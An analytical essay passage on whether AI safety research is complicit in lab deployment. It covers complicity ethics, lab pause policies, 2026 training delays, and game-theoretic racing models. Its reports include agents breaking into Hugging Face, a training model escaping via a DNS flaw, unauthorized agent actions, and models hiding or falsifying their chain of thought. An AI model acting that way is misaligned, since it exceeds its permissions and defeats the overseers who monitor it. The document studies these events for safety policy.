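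A different excuse is that someone else would do it anyway. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who refuses, one refusal saves no beans. Glover points out that refusing may still have side effects, since it may encourage others to refuse, and people who take part may find it easier to do worse things later. He also considers what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who accepted that lies might rule the world as long as it was not through him. Glover is wary of this principle because it can put keeping one's own hands clean above what happens to everyone else.

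Someone who judges actions only by their results should accept the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, if the replacement is certain and would act the same way. But most people would still blame a bandit for stealing a lunch that the next bandit would have stolen. A safety tester differs from the bandit because finding out whether a model can help make a weapon isn't wrong in itself. The worry is that her work contributes to a wrong that other people commit.

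Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin analyse such contributions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat *complicity* as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. How blameworthy it is depends on four things:

- How bad the main wrong is.
- How responsible the contributor is, which depends on whether she acts voluntarily and knows what she is contributing to.
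- How much her contribution matters to the wrong.
- How far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

They also accept that a complicit act can be the right choice, because it may prevent more harm than it helps to cause. The person still has a reason to regret the complicity and to look for a way to reduce it.

Suppose that releasing a model is wrong because it exposes the public to a serious risk for profit. The engineer who trained it and the virologist who tested it may both know this. The engineer contributes more and intends the model to exist. The virologist wants it to be harmless, and she contributes to the wrong mostly through the reassurance her report provides. Her employer could have found another virologist, which makes her contribution less important but doesn't erase it. She is slightly complicit, and whether she should have refused depends on how much her tests reduced the harm.

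### The Rwandan refugee camps

Lepora and Goodin apply their analysis to the aid given to Rwandan refugees in 1994. In July of that year, hundreds of thousands of Rwandans fled into Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, within a few days. They included soldiers, militiamen and officials who had just carried out the genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi. Cholera and other diseases killed close to 50,000 refugees in the first month, and aid agencies rushed in with water, food and medicine.

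The former army and its allies soon controlled the camps. They overstated the number of refugees, kept or sold the extra food, and threatened people who wanted to go home. The agencies were keeping refugees alive, but they were also feeding an army that had committed genocide and was rebuilding its forces for attacks on Rwanda.

In November 1994, a group of agencies publicly warned that they might have to leave the camps if security didn't improve. The United Nations asked governments for troops to police the camps and got almost none. The French section of MSF withdrew around the end of the year, and the International Rescue Committee also left. The Dutch and Belgian sections of MSF stayed into 1995, hoping to reduce the abuses from inside. Other agencies took over work from those that had left. The UN refugee agency stayed throughout and paid Zairean soldiers to keep order. The camps lasted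 until late 1996, when Rwandan and rebel forces attacked them and broke them up.

Judged by Lepora and Goodin's factors, the main wrong was as bad as any could be, and the agencies knew about it by autumn, though they didn't share the killers' aims. In July, staying was easy to defend because stopping aid would have meant mass deaths from cholera. Once the epidemic was over, fewer lives depended on any one agency, while the armed groups gained more from each month of food. An agency could therefore have been right to stay in August and to leave in December.

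Safety researchers face a similar choice. A lab can use their work for its own ends, as the armed groups used food. If one group of researchers leaves, others may replace it. A joint threat to withdraw is stronger than a single departure, but it may still fail if no government will act. A researcher could also stay to finish an urgent safeguard, then leave once her work mainly helps the company's reputation.

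But the stakes in the two cases are too different for the comparison to hold. The refugees were identifiable people who would have died within days without clean water, while both the lives a safety test might save and the harm from a somewhat earlier release are uncertain. This uncertainty makes refusing to do the research less obviously cruel, but it also makes the harm of continuing it harder to establish.

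The wrongdoers are also very different. The men who ran the camps had committed genocide and planned more violence, while the labs don't want a catastrophe and their models are useful to millions of people. Complicity in a reckless release is therefore much less grave than complicity in mass murder, unless the release leads to deaths on a similar scale. But the armed groups stole from the agencies, whereas a lab hires its safety staff and decides what they work on. An outside evaluator with independent funding is in a position closer to an aid agency's. Even so, an agency could stop sending food, while a researcher can't take back a published method.

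### Whether hostility costs influence

Supporters of cooperation reply that critics who treat labs as enemies will lose the ability to change them. Scott Alexander made this argument in 2022 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he argued against safety advocates treating AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Among his reasons was that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to do so in 2044, using dates he admitted he had made up. He added that if the gap were 30 years, the extra time might transform alignment research.

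He also thought safety advocates had much to lose by turning against the labs, and found the case for doing so "pretty slim". Labs funded good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety, but a conflict might lead them to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Labs might also cooperate on temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

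The events of 2026 count against part of this argument, because safety advocates didn't lose their access after criticizing labs publicly, at least in the short run. Coxon publicly accused his employer of gambling with people's lives, and senior staff agreed with him. Five days later, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. After METR published a damaging report about OpenAI, the company pledged to give evaluators permanent access.

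It is less clear that the criticism changed what the companies did. More than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The Hugging Face break-in gave both companies reasons to act even if Coxon had said nothing. paddo also points out that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not the solution. Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

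The episode also gives some support to Alexander's argument. In paddo's view, Coxon's posts spread so widely because people still inside the labs confirmed them. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million views. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had already left, nobody at Anthropic could have backed him up with the same authority. Resignation may therefore work best when some people who agree with it stay.

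Employees who stay at the labs disagree about what the labs should do. Business Today, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reported in November that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. Neither company agreed to stop. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security and might hold back releases at a commercial cost, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

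## Do labs deploy regardless of what safety research finds?

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't agreed to stop training new models, but both delayed or withheld some in 2026. Those decisions help test the premise that labs ignore what researchers find and would deploy just the same if nobody did the research.

A lab that gets a worrying result can withhold the model, delay it, deploy it with limits or deploy it unchanged. Only the last fits the claim that labs ignore findings. But a lab that released a model unchanged despite a warning would have little reason to publish the warning, so labs probably respond less often than the public record suggests.

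A lab also has to decide whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to sell it. A finding can change one of these decisions without changing the others.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise to hold models back came in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

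The pledge always had an exception, in a footnote. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also press the US government to regulate.

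On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the pledge. The current version, 3.1, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. But it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

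The new policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A highly capable model could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development.
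- If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to deploy is greatest. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the commitments don't cover.

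A model may soon meet the definition of highly capable. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. In November, METR published results showing that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. If METR's measure is comparable to Anthropic's, the company is close to the threshold.

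### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It says that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, those labs would set the pace of AI development, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become "less safe". The company adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

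The argument is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A company that stopped for two years might lose the customers and staff who make its safety research possible. After six weeks, it would still have its researchers, its existing models and most of its income. The argument also depends on the assumption that a pause by Anthropic wouldn't persuade anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund think it might have pushed others to act, because a company that gives up revenue over a danger shows that it takes the danger seriously.

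Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He agrees that the retreat from pausing is the policy's biggest change. He says that Anthropic's current safeguards took great effort to build and that the highest security standards aren't achievable now. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate enough.

Anthropic says it also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They add that if Anthropic had left the pledge in place and later used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate the extra risk from its own model. They disliked the new policy at first but came to think it was better for the company to be honest that it wouldn't keep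 the promise than to leave the promise in the policy.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a Risk Report, published every three to six months. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning in the report and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause. Anthropic also mostly writes and judges the reports itself.

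Some critics complained that Anthropic had made its old pledge look more binding than it was. They argued that if the company could revise a promise whenever it became inconvenient, the promise had never bound it. Others think the pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that dropping it was therefore a more serious breach. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* also scorned a later promise to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

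The critics are right that nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the pledge. But an unenforceable promise can still influence a company, because breaking it damages trust, and Anthropic did lose some people's trust when it dropped this one. The episode shows that Anthropic would not bind itself to stop while rivals continued, but not that it ignored a particular finding, since it kept its existing safeguards.

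### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends those safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

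The framework's April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

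Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It presents some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Each clause is reasonable by itself, since one lab's strict safeguards achieve less if criminals can use a rival's model instead. Together, the clauses mean one careless release could give three companies grounds to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the rival's level, but that level might be very low.

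### The pauses and delays of 2026

Written policies show what the labs have left themselves free to do. The table covers what they did in the main cases of 2026.

| Outcome | Case | What the lab had learned | Decision | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model took unauthorized actions | OpenAI halted the release in September | Customers don't want a disobedient agent |
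| Delayed | OpenAI's training, summer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | A pause of two weeks, longer for the largest run | Legal and political trouble |
| Delayed | OpenAI's training, September | A model in training had reached the internet | A halt of up to 11 days | Legal and political trouble |
| Delayed | Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment fell short of a new standard | At least six weeks | Theft of the model would hurt the business |
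| Deployed with limits | GPT-6 Astra | It had Critical cyber capability | OpenAI restricted its cyber functions | Misuse could bring lawsuits |
| Deployed with limits | Claude Opus 5.5 | It might help someone make a known weapon | Anthropic added classifiers | Misuse could bring lawsuits |
| Deployed unchanged | No well-documented case | | | Labs rarely publish warnings they ignore |

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause in training that prepares models for deployment lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

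On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system. This gave it limited internet access, and it contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, caught the model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI described the incident again in a statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of that statement, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. That would make the pause 11 days long if it began on the day of the incident, but six if it began on 25 September, the date Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement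 de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) gives for the general suspension. Accounts also differ on the cause, with KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linking the pause to a different set of incidents.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that labs ignore what they learn. The September warning came from the monitor, which was a product of safety research. But OpenAI was responding to things its models had already done, and a company whose agents have just broken into another business has legal and political reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. A forecast that a model might do something similar next year could have less effect.

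A pause in training also doesn't stop a company from selling models it has already finished. Le Recul reports that OpenAI released a new model with a Critical cybersecurity rating four days after the September suspension.

Anthropic also acted after Claude hacked three organisations. It reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed the hacks on 30 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, so a badly designed one can teach it to attack real systems.

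On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which no incident had prompted. The company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January because it wanted better alignment and security first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

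Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and has used the time for safety work. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has also moved dozens of people from building and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more. Smaller research projects continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they will make up some of the lost time.

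Outsiders can't check this delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and had said the purpose was to protect the model from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something. But the model is also a valuable commercial asset, so a company that cared nothing about catastrophic risk might have delayed to protect it too.

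Anthropic has also put off some releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today reports that the pause covers only some of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause began after that or it doesn't cover every new model.

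Amodei has described two longer delays. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months, although it might have beaten ChatGPT to market. The company wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. Tech Trenches quotes a later post in which he wrote that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and gave up much of its lead. Mowshowitz is more guarded about the company's record. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

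Google comes closest to being a lab that deployed without changing anything in response to a safety finding, but the evidence is thin. In May 2026, its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test of its cyber skills. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this four months later, in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article reposted by Freedom Bunker. This doesn't prove that Google ignored the break-ins, because it may have changed its tests or safeguards privately.

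A lab can also avoid awkward findings by testing less thoroughly, which some of OpenAI's testers feared would happen when the company cut their testing time in 2025. The record may then show no known problems for a model that was released after three days of tests.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior.

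That behavior could be a sign of catastrophic risk, because an agent that exceeds its authority during a test might also do so when it controls a power station's software. But it is also a fault that customers would notice. Someone who asks an agent to update a website doesn't want it to log in to other people's accounts. OpenAI therefore had a reason to withhold the model even if it cared only about sales.

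The release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gives some support to this commercial explanation. OpenAI sold that model, with restrictions, despite its Critical cyber rating, but held back the model whose fault would have bothered ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists the November release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

OpenAI may instead have treated the models differently because it had a remedy for only one of them. It can train a model to refuse requests for cyberattacks and give only vetted users full access. These measures don't help much when a user asks for something harmless and the agent decides to break the rules. The known cases can't separate the two explanations, because none involves a model that customers liked and that behaved well in normal use but posed a rare, catastrophic danger with no good safeguard.

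### Models that labs keep for themselves

A company that withholds a model from customers can still let its own staff use it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debate about this inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources told Axios that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

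The sources blamed two developments. First, more capable models are better at reward hacking, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Second, the most advanced models now show less of their chain of thought, which researchers have relied on to spot signs of trouble. Some hide it completely or write a misleading version for the people checking it. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

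One proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the labs and offer outsiders only limited products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements and Anthropic to its pretraining delay. Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models.

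Axios' sources are mostly anonymous, and their number doesn't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that its unreleased models are much more powerful than its products.

A withheld model can still do harm in several ways:

- It can attack outsiders. OpenAI hadn't released the models that broke into Hugging Face.
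- It can misuse the access that employees give it. According to IT之家, OpenAI's staff can connect internal models to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. OpenAI recognises that this increases the risk.
- It can interfere with later models. Anthropic's policy describes how a model in heavy use at an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence about whether they are safe.
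- Someone can steal it or misuse it from inside. Anthropic notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than products.

Withholding a model can even increase some of these dangers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that releasing a model would cause 10 units of expected harm and using it internally would cause 4. If a bad test result lowers the probability of release from 80 to 20 percent and internal use continues, total expected harm falls from 12 units to 6. But the company might then use the model much more heavily in its own research to recoup some of the cost of training it. If this raised the harm from internal use to 9 units, the total would be 11, only 1 unit lower than before the test.

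The labs have started to treat internal use as a separate risk. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build more capable ones, which gives people some time to study it. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. UNN also reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which goes further than delaying its sale.

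OpenAI has concentrated on monitoring and stopping its models. It already asks for a safety case before training continues, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says fully rigorous ones are still an aspiration. In November it introduced Control Room, which lets staff or a monitoring model stop any research task within 35 seconds. The Insider reports that agentic tasks need an approved safety justification and that all the models stop if Control Room fails.

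The company has also let outsiders examine its internal use. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

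### How far the premise holds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed what they sold, or when, after learning of a danger, so it is false that they ignore findings when releasing a particular model. Much less is documented about Google, Meta and xAI. KTVU lists a hack by Meta's Muse model alongside Google's, but the list doesn't show what either company decided afterwards. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are the two best-documented labs, the available evidence is a poor guide to how the most careless lab behaves.

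The premise is much closer to the truth for AI development as a whole. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But they proposed common limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities rather than a halt. The limits could change as safeguards improved, and they thought common standards would let careful companies keep developing more capable models without falling behind.

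Findings have therefore mostly changed the timing of deployment and the safeguards that come with it. Whether a delay of a few weeks helps depends on what the lab does with the time. OpenAI cut its training models off from the internet before it resumed, and Anthropic is strengthening its security. In the earlier notation, *p* may end up about the same while *h* falls. Someone who expects a lab to deploy eventually could still think it worth finding faults that the lab will spend six weeks fixing.

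People who think the hardest problems will take years to solve consider six weeks far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a lab that responds to every fixable fault could still deploy a system that nobody knows how to control.

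The other half of the premise, that labs would deploy even without the research, is harder to test because no frontier lab has released a model with no safety work. OpenAI's framework made safeguards a condition of releasing GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the company's safety researchers have some influence. That influence is limited because the company's leaders can overrule the researchers or decide that weaker safeguards are enough.

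Labs also held back in 2026 under unusual conditions. Several had embarrassing incidents within a few months, and politicians and their own employees were pressing them to slow down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, and it now cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules. If a rival overtook either company during its next pause, its published policies would not stop it from ending the pause early.

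## How much of a safety gain do competing labs give back?

Competition can also undo part of a safety gain even if every lab keeps its promises. If research makes a model less dangerous, its developer may release it sooner or to more people, and rivals may then hurry to keep up. The research still does good overall if the extra use causes less harm than the research prevents.

### How much extra deployment cancels a gain

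Let *r* be the fraction by which research cuts the harm from each unit of deployment, such as a month of public use. Let *d* be the fraction by which the lab increases deployment in response. Harm is then (1 − *r*) × (1 + *d*) times what it would have been, so the research helps only if

*d* < *r* / (1 − *r*).

These numbers are invented for illustration. If research cuts the harm by 20 percent, the lab would have to deploy 25 percent more to cancel the gain. It would have to double deployment to cancel a 50 percent cut, and deploy ten times as much to cancel a 90 percent cut. A 5 percent cut is much easier to cancel. If a lab sells a model for a year before replacing it, releasing it three weeks early adds almost 6 percent to its time on sale, which is enough.

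Research can also affect whether anyone stops the lab. Let *q* be the probability that something outside the lab, such as a law or a court order, prevents deployment. If reassuring research lowers this probability to *q′*, it does net harm when

*q* − *q′* > (1 − *q*) × *r* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a law will stop a model, and research would cut the model's harm by 20 percent. The research does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a stop below 37.5 percent. If the chance of a stop was only 10 percent, research that eliminated that chance would still do net good as long as it cut the model's harm by more than 10 percent. Someone who expects Congress to pass strict rules next year therefore has more reason to worry about a reassuring report than someone who thinks labs will deploy their models anyway.

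Both formulas need an estimate of how labs and governments would respond. Economists have built models of competing labs, which bear only on the labs' response.

### A model of three racing labs

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models AI development during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At what Gan calls full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

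The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its *hazard* is the rate per month at which it happens, if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [*state*(*F*) + *step*(*F*) × *speed*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the AI's capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and *speed* is how much *F* rises each month. The *state* term is the monthly hazard from having a model that capable in use. The *step* term is the hazard from training a more capable one, whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

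A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each capability level, but it also spends longer at each dangerous one. Slowing down helps only if the added knowledge lowers risk by more than the extra time raises it.

Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. This figure is a judgment he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He repeats some calculations with 25 percent.

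In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a case close to the "anyway" premise, in which a lab reaches every level of capability on the same date as it otherwise would but moves some computing power from customers to safety research. Customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff. The lab puts relatively more into safety early on, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent or, in the less dangerous scenario, from 25 to 14 percent. The total hazard falls by about half in both scenarios. For the same loss of services, the best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

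Those figures assume that no lab speeds up. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that choose their own speed. A lab that finishes the takeoff earlier is more likely to win a prize for commercial leadership, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. A lab that speeds up therefore raises the danger for all three but considers only the danger to itself. Without the prize, the three labs would slow down enough to cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent.

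If safety research became 1.25 times as productive and the labs did not speed up, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, which by Gan's formula would shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 17. The risk would then fall only to 66 percent, so the labs would give back about a quarter of the gain. The table includes the other productivity levels he tested.

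| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their speed | Capability research after labs adjust | Risk after labs adjust | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | No gain to lose |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | No gain to lose |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

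In these cases the labs give back 26 to 34 percent of the gain, well short of the 100 percent that would make the research useless. A month of delay lets labs learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous levels. When the danger ahead is smaller, that month is worth less to them, so they speed up.

Labs also race faster when safety research is less productive, because they then learn too little from a month of waiting to justify the delay. When safety research is 0.75 times as productive as in the baseline, the labs put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk is about three points higher than if they had not sped up.

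This result counts against withholding safety research to slow the labs down. In Wei Dai's argument, labs wait because they can see unsolved problems, whereas in Gan's model they wait because they will know more later. If research produced no safety knowledge, even a common rule wouldn't slow them in Gan's model. Withholding research can slow the labs in some of Gan's cases. If productivity fell from 1.25 times the baseline to the baseline, they would cut capability research from 61 to 50 percent, but the risk would still rise from 66 to 75 percent.

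The model leaves out Dai's main worry because it assumes that labs know how large the danger is and that safety knowledge reduces all of it in the same proportion. If research reduced only the dangers that lab leaders could see, they might speed up as if every danger had fallen, and the labs could give back far more than a third of the gain.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan also calculates that if one of the three labs cut capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. If a common rule held all three labs to 0.06 percent, the risk would fall to 6 percent and the takeoff would last 69 months. One lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of that reduction in risk.

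Most of the pausing lab's effect on the risk comes from removing its own share of the hazard. If its rivals had kept racing at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. These figures don't support Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. But the three labs in the model are equally dangerous, whereas Anthropic's concern is that less careful labs would take the lead. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to one lab's slight slowdown by speeding up.

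A weaker common rule achieves much less. If it can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version leaves a 47 percent risk. Extra safety research with no delay left a similar risk, 51 percent, but only if the labs don't speed up.

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. He treats this as an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

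Gan is the sole author of both working papers. He reports that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and that he checked the output himself. The main inputs are judgments, and the 75 percent figure is far above the 5 to 10 percent typical in surveys of AI researchers. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and he sets the strength of the competition to match. The losses of 26 to 34 percent come from the 75 percent scenario, and labs might respond differently in a safer one.

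The racing labs in Gan's model also can't choose how much computing power to devote to safety. When Gan raises the required share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs race harder, putting all the rest into capability research and leaving none for customers, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. This result is somewhat relevant to the White House Accord, which asks labs for safety controls but doesn't limit their speed.

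### Other models of the race

Gan's work belongs to a literature that goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team's score is its skill minus the effort it puts into safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The more careful the winner was, the more likely its AI is to be safe. Teams put less effort into safety to win, and the danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see a rival succeed. It also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. The model doesn't include separate safety research, so it can explain why labs reduce their safety effort but not how much of a research gain they would keep.

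*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to that question. In its model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The result depends on θ (theta), which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1 percent and a lab does no more safety work, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by θ percent.

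Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power a lab uses for them. If θ is 2, a lab that doubles the computing power for both cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by about 19 percent. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical labs safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. Safety research that makes capable systems easier to control would lower θ. If it brought θ from above 1 to below 1, later growth in computing power would make the labs safer, an added benefit that the break-even arithmetic leaves out.

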